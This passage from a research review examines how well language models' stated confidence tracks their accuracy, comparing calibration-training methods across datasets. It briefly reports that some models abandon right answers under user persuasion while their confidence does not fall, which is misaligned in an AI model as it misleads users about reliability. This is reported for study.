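On arithmetic, the pattern reversed. The same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with output consistency, so the model did predict low accuracy for wrong answers that it gave consistently. Most of the other models behaved similarly. On average, the correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, and 0.27 lower on arithmetic.

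### Familiar questions and distant ones

Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. If training on arithmetic had taught the models to detect their errors in general, they should have been able to detect them on other subjects too.

| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
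| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

For the models trained on arithmetic, confidence tracked accuracy only on arithmetic questions. On academic and medical questions, their confidence tracked output consistency, as it did for the other models.

Yax and colleagues propose that what a model's confidence reflects depends on how similar a test question is to the training questions. To measure similarity, they used a separate model that converts text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They calculated each test question's average distance from its 100 nearest training questions. Confidence was closer to accuracy on nearby questions and closer to consistency on distant ones. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation.

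The order in which the models learned fits this account. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, their confidence first began to track the consistency of their outputs on both training and test questions. With more training, it tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on the test questions. The later training seems to have taught the models which training questions they get wrong, but little about how to recognize an error on a new topic.

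Yax and colleagues compare confidence that follows consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model uses a property of its own state that is available for any question. They compare confidence that follows accuracy to third-person knowledge, which an outside observer could also acquire by watching how the model does on each kind of question. The observer could not use that knowledge to predict how the model will do on a kind of question they haven't seen it answer.

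The experiments do not rule out another explanation for the arithmetic result. The adapters change the network, so training on 108,000 arithmetic questions may have taught it enough arithmetic to recognize the right option. It could then compare that option with the original model's choice. This would be real error detection, but it would come from learning arithmetic, so it would not help with an unfamiliar fact in medicine.

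A probe at the end of the network might copy output consistency from the option probabilities, which the network computes from the same activations. To check this, Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence on the medical and academic questions still followed consistency. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy almost disappeared. Copying from the output therefore does not explain the main result. However, the correlation for distance fell from 0.49 to 0.07, so the similarity account holds only for a probe at the end.

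These experiments differ from ordinary calibration training. The questions were multiple-choice, and the models were small, had weights stored at reduced precision, and could not reason before answering. The probe produced its number before the model had answered, so the model had no answer to check, and the trained networks could no longer answer questions at all. It is therefore unclear whether the confidence that a larger model states after training with a method such as RLCR also follows output consistency on unfamiliar subjects. Yax and colleagues are suitably cautious, saying only that calibration training may not teach models to detect their confident errors in general.

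Even so, output consistency can be useful. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested ways to detect errors that take little compute, using an Apple model that runs on users' devices. The model's verbalized confidence averaged about 99%, so it gave almost no information. Agreement among five sampled answers was the only signal that worked on both trivia and maths problems. But in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), consistency stopped working after post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. For 68.4% of the post-trained models' confident errors, ten additional samples all repeated the same invented name or entity.

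### When stated confidence ignores the answer

A model that states its confidence after answering could, in principle, check its answer for errors first. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) found in *ADVICE* that models without calibration training make little use of the answer when they state their confidence.

Researchers gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the different confidence levels. For most pairs of answers, the probabilities were nearly the same. An analysis of attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier parts of a text, showed that the stated confidence depended more on the question than on the answer. When the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless filler tokens, Llama and Mistral 7B still mostly stated high confidence.

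ADVICE, the remedy proposed in the paper of the same name, trains the model on pairs of answers. Each pair contained the model's correct answer to a TriviaQA question and a wrong answer sampled from the same model. Training raised confidence in the right answer, lowered it in the wrong one, and pushed the two confidence scores towards a sum of 100%. The method used only 1,000 to 2,000 questions per model, and the accuracy of Gemma and Llama stayed within three points of its earlier level. After training, confidence fell sharply when the answer was missing.

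The AUROC of stated confidence improved on the training subject and improved less on MMLU (academic subjects) and LogiQA (logic puzzles).

| Model | TriviaQA: before | After | MMLU: before | After | LogiQA: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

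Seo and colleagues conclude that ignoring the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence, but their comparison of ADVICE with ConfTuner makes this less certain. ConfTuner trains on one answer per question, without contrasting it with another, yet it gave Mistral and Gemma a higher AUROC than ADVICE did on all three datasets. It did worse than ADVICE for Llama. ConfTuner may also make confidence depend more on the answer, but Seo and colleagues did not measure this.

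The choice of training pairs is a more serious problem for detecting confident errors. Every right answer in the training set is the one the model usually gives, and every wrong answer is an alternative it gave when sampled at random. The model could therefore learn to state high confidence in its usual answer and low confidence in any other. That rule fits every training pair, but it produces high confidence when the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question. ADVICE makes confidence depend on the answer, but this training set cannot teach the model to state low confidence in its usual answer.

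Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested more directly whether stated confidence separates a right answer from a plausible wrong one. They inserted answers into the replies of five open models and had each model write only the probability that the answer was correct. The models had no calibration training and no information about where the answers came from. The plausible wrong answers were ones that another model had given to the same question.

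On average, the right answer received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than the plausible wrong one. It received more in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, the right answer received the higher stated confidence in 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Stated confidence averaged only 18% when Kim and Kang inserted an absurd answer (the right answer to a different question). The models could apparently tell whether an answer was of a suitable kind, but much less often whether it was true. Wording also affected confidence. On TriviaQA, the models gave the standard form of a right answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form, twice the average difference between right and wrong answers.

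When a model had got a question wrong, it also gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the right one. The models had no information about who wrote each answer, so Kim and Kang suggest that the gap may reflect agreement with what the model already believes rather than a preference for its own work. If so, stated confidence measures how well an answer fits the model's beliefs, which is close to what Yax and colleagues found with their probe.

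### Confidence as willingness to commit

Stated confidence may also indicate whether the model will stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with a procedure adapted from experiments in which rats make a choice and then either wait for their reward or give up. A model answered a question and separately stated its confidence. Later, it was given its answer back and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model was not told about this later decision before it stated its confidence.

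In four models that answered without reasoning at length, numerical confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68. In most cases it predicted the later decision better, with an AUROC typically 0.20 higher. The probabilities of the answer options predicted correctness better than numerical confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and they predicted the decision about as well as they predicted correctness.

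This difference could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict abstention very well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence explained by the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. Stated confidence thus contains a component that influences abstention but is almost unrelated to whether the answer is right.

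None of these models had been through calibration training. Such training might reduce this component, but Kumaran did not test that.

### Unreported knowledge or undetectable error

Researchers explain confident errors in two ways, which lead to different expectations about training. In the first, the model's activations contain a fair estimate of its accuracy, but the model fails to report it. In the second, the model has learned a false belief that its activations don't distinguish from a true one, so it has no sign of the error to report.

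Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, defend the first explanation. They had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with that share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes' directions in the model's activations were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the direction for stated confidence was no more aligned with the direction for accuracy than chance would produce.

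Miao and Ungar then used *steering*, which changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. They found the vector by prompting the model to be more or less confident about the same question and taking the difference between the activations. Adding the vector raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. For each question, they chose how much to steer so that the stated confidence would be close to the first probe's estimate.

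On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B, from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had no calibration training, although the probe was trained on correctness labels. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor verbalized calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

The steering results are good evidence that a model's activations contain a better estimate than the number it states. But they do not show that this estimate accounts for settled errors, because Miao and Ungar did not control for output consistency. The medical probe in Yax and colleagues' experiment had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, close to Miao and Ungar's 0.80, yet it followed consistency more closely than accuracy and missed many settled errors. A correlation of about 0.8 could therefore come from a probe that detects settled errors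 or from one that mostly follows consistency.

Testing on mathematics makes the two even harder to tell apart. A model that fails at a calculation often gets a different wrong result each time, so an estimate based only on consistency would do well. The lower ECE is also not evidence that the model is better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Yax and colleagues tentatively defend the second explanation. If a model holds false beliefs as firmly as true ones, agreement with its own beliefs may be the best available estimate of correctness, and errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports this view with an analysis of models' internal processing. When a model hallucinates because of a misleading association in its training text, this processing resembles the recall of a real fact, while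 other hallucinations look different.

Each explanation fits different errors. Unreported knowledge can explain why a model that names three different birthplaces in five attempts states 90% confidence each time. Its output probabilities reflect the disagreement, and training or steering could lower the stated confidence. Unreported knowledge could also explain some of the cases Simhi and colleagues collected, in which a model answers wrongly after one introduction and correctly after another, since the model evidently stores the right answer. Undetectable error fits popular misconceptions and invented facts that the model repeats in every sample and after every introduction. For those, training on the model's own correctness can teach it that it does badly on certain kinds of question, but may not help on a subject it has not seen.

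An experiment could separate the explanations by removing output consistency as a clue:

1. Take a model that has been through calibration training, have it answer each question many times, and keep only the questions on which nearly all its answers agree.
2. Match the right and wrong answers for output consistency, so that consistency cannot distinguish them.
3. Train a probe on some subjects, test it on others, and compare its AUROC with that of the model's stated confidence.
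4. Repeat the test with the activations of an unrelated model that reads the same questions and answers.

If the first model's probe separates right answers from wrong ones on new subjects but the model's stated confidence does not, the model contains information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. If neither does better than chance, neither method can detect the errors. If the probe works only on the training subjects, the probe has learned where the model tends to fail. The fourth step checks whether the signal is specific to the model's own state or could be picked up from the question alone.

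Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, ran a similar experiment on models that had no calibration training. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. As models grew larger, other errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. They then measured how well several signals separated each type of error from right answers, for four models and two datasets. The table gives the range of AUROC values.

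| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy could not detect self-consistent errors, as its definition implies. The probes did worse on these errors than on others, but still much better than chance, even on a dataset they had not been trained on. A probe that relied only on consistency could not have done this. So a model's activations contain some information about its self-consistent errors, and the general claim that such errors are undetectable from the model's internals is too strong.

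However, little of this information seems to be available only to the model. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.83. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models that read the same questions and answers reached 0.81. The probes may mainly detect which questions are hard or which answers look doubtful, as an outside observer could. Tan and colleagues also did not limit the right answers to consistent ones. The test on the other dataset was not very demanding, because trivia and science questions are fairly similar.

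Current evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Models without calibration training often state much higher confidence than their activations justify, and training can correct this. The signal is weaker for errors that a model makes consistently, and experiments with trained probes suggest that calibration training makes little use of it outside familiar subjects. A second model helps with these errors because models tend to differ in the errors they make consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong in the same way.

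## Whether calibration carries over to other subjects and tasks

Yax and colleagues trained probes that tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training questions, but on very different questions the probes tracked output consistency instead. This matters because developers can't predict what people will ask, and many of the questions a model gets in use will be *out-of-domain*, meaning that they come from tasks or subjects not used in calibration training.

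A question can differ from the training questions in subject, such as contract law instead of film trivia, or in difficulty, even within the same subject. The request for confidence can also change. A model that has learned to rate a single answer may have to choose which of two questions it is more likely to get right, or rate an answer after a user has disputed it. Most tests change subject and difficulty together, so it is often unclear which caused a failure.

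### How a change in difficulty breaks calibration

The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. If group k contains a share wₖ of the answers, with mean confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

ECE = Σ wₖ|cₖ − aₖ| ≥ |Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)| = |mean confidence − accuracy|.

A model's expected calibration error (ECE) on a task is at least the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in that difference but not in ECE. Suppose a model's confidence averages 62% both on a task where it is right 62% of the time and on another where it is right 10% of the time. Its ECE on the second task is at least 0.52, however its confidence varies across answers.

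A model that can tell its better answers from its worse ones will lower its average confidence on a harder task, but not by enough. Suppose the model relies on one cue, which accompanies 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. On a training task with 60% accuracy, it learns to state 80% when the cue is present and 30% when it is absent. It then moves to a task with 10% accuracy, where the cue accompanies right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

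| | Training task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 10% |
| Right when the cue is present | 80% | 23% |
| Right when the cue is absent | 30% | 3% |
| Mean stated confidence | 60% | 47.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.375 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On the harder task, the cue accompanies 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35% of the answers, and only 8/35, or about 23%, of those answers are right. The model still states 80% confidence in all of them. It discriminates between right and wrong answers as well as before, but it is now heavily overconfident when the cue is present. To stay calibrated, it would also have to recognize that the task is harder.

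In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a simplified version of CoCA, a method in which the model states its confidence before it starts reasoning. The trained model came close to the extreme case of always stating the same number. On new mathematics problems, its ECE was only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.51. Its ECE was 0.19 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 0.18 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on SimpleQA. The model's accuracy on the four tests was 83%, 61%, 62% and 5%, so stating 80.5% for every answer would have given almost exactly the same ECEs. The low error on mathematics came from stated confidence that happened to be close to the model's accuracy on that test.

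### RLCR outside its training subject

Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on HotpotQA, then tested it on six other datasets. Its average ECE was 0.21 on those datasets, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. On the same six datasets, the base model's average ECE was 0.40 and that of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was 0.46, so ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse on other subjects. When the ordinarily trained model stated 80% to 90% confidence on these datasets, it was right only about 30% of the time.

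The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives each method's ECE. The confidence is the number the model stated, except for the two classifiers that rate the ordinarily trained model's answers. One classifier was trained with the log score and the other with the Brier score.

| Test | RLCR: right | Base model | Ordinary RL | Log classifier | Brier classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
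| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
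| Average | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

RLCR's largest calibration error is on SimpleQA, where it is mostly overconfident, and its second largest is on CommonsenseQA, where it is mostly underconfident. Only 12% of its SimpleQA answers were right, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the ECE of 0.34. Only 9% of its CommonsenseQA answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the ECE of 0.30. If nearly all of each error is in its main direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, 61% on CommonsenseQA and 66% on GSM8K, while its accuracy on these tests ranged from 12% to 91%. Untrained models showed the same hard-easy pattern on LifeEval, and calibration training did not remove it.

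The Brier classifier's lower ECE on SimpleQA (0.06) is probably not a real advantage over RLCR. Its AUROC there was 0.60, the same as RLCR's, so it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, where 80% of the answers were right, it had an ECE of 0.63, so most of its error there must have been underconfidence. The classifier seems to give low ratings to much that is unfamiliar, which leads to a low ECE on SimpleQA because seven in eight answers there are wrong.

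The untrained model's ECE of 0.00 on CommonsenseQA and the 0.09 after ordinary reinforcement learning call for similar caution. Damani and colleagues call the ordinarily trained model's agreement with accuracy spurious, because it states 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset and all the methods happen to be right about 90% of the time on this one. RLCR's confidence was less well calibrated on CommonsenseQA but separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the base model and 0.50 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

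The average result held for more than one model. With OLMo-2-7B, the ECE on the six datasets was 0.20 after RLCR and 0.48 after ordinary reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.17 and 0.29. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on the other datasets than on HotpotQA, where its ECE was 0.23, so calibration must depend on more than distance from the training subject.

Training on mathematics transferred slightly less well. On five other datasets, the average ECE was 0.25 after RLCR, compared with 0.49 after ordinary reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, the maths-trained model had an ECE of 0.18, six times that of the model trained on HotpotQA itself. The version with a supervised warm-up had a lower average ECE (0.18), but it was right only 43.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that it often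 reached the right answer in its reasoning, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, but also raised the ECE to 0.21. The model had apparently learned from mathematics that answers are numbers, and part of its failure on other datasets had little to do with confidence.

It is not yet known why RLCR carries over better than a classifier. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: RLCR reasons about uncertainty in words, uses one network for both the answer and the confidence, and keeps adjusting confidence as accuracy improves during training. They tested only the first. Without the written analysis, RLCR's average ECE on the six datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, so the analysis explains a small part of the benefit. They expect longer training on more varied questions to reduce the remaining error.

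### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues argue that part of the problem is what training compares confidence with. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate how often it solves similar problems, but after answering, it can judge that particular answer. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence at both points. Training compares the first number with the share of right answers among all the model's attempts at the problem, and the second with whether the answer in that attempt is right. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the target for the first number is 0.6 in every attempt, while the target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other four.

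The method needs a warm-up phase that trains only the first number. That number's target is the same for every attempt at a problem, so its reward varies little between attempts and the other rewards outweigh it. When the researchers trained everything together from the start, the first number collapsed to a handful of values. The warm-up took the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and the first 100 steps with the 30-billion-parameter model.

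All training used mathematics problems with numerical answers. The next table gives the ECE of stated confidence. For CALIBER, stated confidence is the number given after the answer.

| Test | 7B: ordinary RL | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: ordinary RL | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New maths problems | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
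| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Finlay and colleagues chose the best stage of each training run by its calibration and discrimination on the same maths problems used in the first row, so that row somewhat overstates how well every method performs. They did not choose again for the other three tests, so those are the fairer comparison. The 30-billion-parameter model's ECE of 0.025 on GPQA shows that confidence learned on maths can be very well calibrated on science questions.

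They treat SimpleQA separately because every method was right only about 5% of the time, leaving few right answers for estimating calibration and discrimination. That is a good reason for caution about the AUROC, but a weaker one for the ECE, because a model's average confidence is easy to measure over the test's 4,326 questions. With 5% accuracy, an ECE of 0.296 means that the smaller model's confidence averaged between 25% and 35%. The model was therefore much less confident on these harder questions than on the other tests, but its confidence was still at least five times its accuracy.

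Matching each number to the right target seems to matter mostly outside the training subject. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the smaller model was slightly better calibrated on new maths problems, with an ECE of 0.024, but its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.296 to 0.529. The larger model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.025 to 0.143. A developer who tested only on the training subject would have had no reason to prefer CALIBER for the smaller model.

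CALIBER mainly improved the level of confidence, since it did not rank answers better than the alternatives. On TriviaQA, the smaller model's AUROC was 0.81 with both CALIBER and RLCR, and 0.84 with a simpler method that trained a single number on the share of right attempts. On the three unfamiliar tests, seeing its own answer raised the smaller model's confidence by an average of only 5 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by only 4 when it was wrong. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the first number teaches the model to use cues in the question about subject, format and difficulty. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers have not tested it directly.

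### Medicine, law and comparing two questions

Supervised training can also carry over to new subjects. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic questions (MMLU-Pro), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). They sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share that matched the most common answer. The target confidence was the average accuracy on all questions with the same level of agreement, plus a little random noise. For example, if accuracy was 35% on questions where eight of the ten answers agreed, the target for those questions was about 35%.

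The models were then tested on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal reasoning (LegalBench). The "one answer" columns refer to training on stated confidence alone.

| Model and test | ECE: before | One answer | Both tasks | AUROC: before | One answer | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
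| GPT-4.1-mini, misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, medicine | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, law | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, misconceptions | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Llama's results in medicine and law are among the best out-of-domain results for any calibration training. On misconceptions, calibration got worse in both models, perhaps again because of difficulty, although the paper does not mark the change as statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, and GPT-4.1-mini answered only about 20% of the remaining mathematics questions and 50% of the remaining trivia questions correctly. The misconception questions have only two options, and both models got about 80% of them right. A model that learned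 its confidence on hard questions could easily be underconfident on these.

The choice of training subject made a large difference. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on trivia fell from 0.41 to 0.04 after training on academic questions alone. After training on trivia alone, its ECE on mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.38, and its accuracy dropped from 21% to 6%. The model's ECE fell in all six combinations of one training subject and a different test subject. Its AUROC improved in five of the six, sometimes only slightly, and got worse when the model was trained on mathematics and tested on trivia.

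The "both tasks" columns concern a different kind of confidence question, in which the model sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both. If rating one answer and comparing two questions drew on the same estimate, training on either task should improve the other, but it mostly didn't. After training on comparisons alone, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE in medicine rose from 0.23 to 0.27 and its AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.69. The lack of improvement in ECE is unsurprising because comparison training contains no numerical confidence ratings, but AUROC could have improved without them.

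In the other direction, training on single answers made the model no better at picking which of two medical questions had the more consistent answers, and slightly worse at this for legal questions. But it did get better at picking the medical question it went on to answer correctly, from 66% to 74% of the pairs where only one answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two skills separately. That is plausible, but exceptions like this one suggest the separation is incomplete.

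Training on both tasks together worked better than training on stated confidence alone. Over the three unfamiliar tests combined, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama. However, Llama's comparisons did not benefit. The joint training presumably also used more examples, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Reasoning and retrieval

*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) proposes that confidence means different things in two families of tasks, those that depend on reasoning and those that require the model to find information in a text and copy it. Calibration training on one task carries over to others in the same family. Among reasoning tasks, it often improves calibration without reducing accuracy, and the models begin to check their own work and vary the length of their reasoning with their confidence. Training across the families makes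 both calibration and accuracy worse.

The proposed remedy is to separate doubt about whether the model has found the right evidence from doubt about whether it has reasoned correctly. Suppose a model must work out from a long contract when a notice period ends. It has a 90% chance of finding the right clause and, if it does, a 60% chance of calculating the date correctly. Its answer then has about a 54% chance of being right. A model that learned its confidence only from copying tasks might state 90%, because those tasks only required finding the passage. According to the paper, supervised fine-tuning that separates the two kinds of uncertainty restores the transfer of calibration between the task families.

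Other evidence only partly supports the idea of families. GPT-4.1-mini's drop in mathematical accuracy after training on trivia is the kind of harm the paper describes, although trivia requires recall rather than retrieval from a text. But RLCR improved calibration across families without such harm. HotpotQA supplies the paragraphs that contain the answer, yet after training on it, the model's ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.49 to 0.19, with nearly the same accuracy. Training on mathematics also improved calibration on HotpotQA. Steyvers and colleagues trained on mathematics and trivia together, using a single confidence number, and the results on each were about as good as with separate training. The claim that one number cannot serve both families is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it may hold for particular training methods.

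A similar divide appears in models without any calibration training. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that share a starting point but differ in their later training. Qwen2.5-32B is an ordinary chat model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned to reason by imitating long solutions from the DeepSeek-R1 project, and Skywork-32B then received further reinforcement learning. All three stated their confidence in words or numbers after reasoning. The last column shows refusals on SimpleQA and FreshQA, a second set of factual questions.

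| Model | AIME: right | AIME: ECE | AIME: AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 76 |
| Skywork-32B | 51.3% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 63 |

On mathematics, the reasoning models have much lower ECE, but most of the fall from Qwen2.5-32B to R1-Distill comes from higher accuracy. The figures imply that Qwen2.5-32B stated about 85% confidence on average. If R1-Distill had done the same, its ECE could have been as low as 0.19, below its actual 0.24. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that its confidence improved. Skywork's average confidence was probably about 70%, so reinforcement learning seems to have lowered confidence as well as made it better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

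Learning to reason brought these models no such benefit on factual questions. The two reasoning models almost stopped saying "I don't know", and their accuracy on SimpleQA stayed at about 7%. Zeng and colleagues computed the ECE only over questions that a model attempted, so the reasoning models' figures include many questions that the chat model declined. Even on questions that both kinds of model attempted, the smaller reasoning models were generally not much more accurate than the chat models. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 did better than the chat model DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE on SimpleQA of 0.32 compared with 0.51, though it also declined far fewer questions. Zeng and colleagues therefore limit their warning about a "reasoning tax" to small models.

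### After a user disputes the answer

Confidence can also become less well calibrated within a single conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models a question, then replied with a message meant to persuade them to change their answer. The models had no calibration training. The table gives the ECE of their verbalized confidence in the first answer and in the answer after the message.

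| Model | TriviaQA: first | Second | SciQ: first | Second | Natural Questions: first | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The subject stays the same here, but the model is right less often. Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its confidence did not fall accordingly. Zhang and colleagues examined this most closely with a different measure, the average probability of the answer's tokens. In 23.7% of the conversations in which that probability rose after the message, Llama had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In those cases, the increase would have misled a reader who took it as a sign of greater certainty after reconsideration.

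The proposed remedy, MTCal, is a probe that estimates confidence from the model's activations at each turn. It is trained to match the accuracy of groups of answers, which are formed by token probability separately for each turn. After the persuasive message, its ECE was between 0.02 and 0.09 on every combination of model and dataset. The activations therefore allow a calibrated estimate even after persuasion, but the probe does not change the model's stated confidence. This work did not test whether a model trained with RLCR or CALIBER would lower its stated confidence after giving in to a user.

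### Better than no training, but how good?

There is good evidence that calibration training beats no training out of domain. RLCR roughly halved the average ECE on unfamiliar datasets, several other models showed similar gains, and supervised training improved calibration in medicine and law.

The size of this gain depends on which tests the researchers chose. Untrained models state high confidence almost everywhere, and training usually lowers it, which improves calibration on hard tests but can worsen it on easy ones. Training clearly raised the ECE on two tests, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, and the models answered about 80% to 90% of the questions correctly on both. A set of mostly easy tests might therefore have favoured the untrained models. The improvement in AUROC is stronger evidence that the benefits of training carry over, because AUROC doesn't depend on the general level of confidence.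 RLCR raised the average AUROC on the six datasets from 0.54 to 0.68.

A useful baseline for assessing the pessimistic reading is a model that states its average accuracy on the test as its confidence in every answer. The table compares this baseline's Brier score with those of RLCR, trained on HotpotQA, and the 30-billion-parameter CALIBER model, trained on mathematics.

| Test | RLCR | Constant at RLCR's accuracy | CALIBER | Constant at CALIBER's accuracy |
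|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SimpleQA | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| MATH-500 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| GSM8K | 0.14 | 0.12 | – | – |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | – | – |

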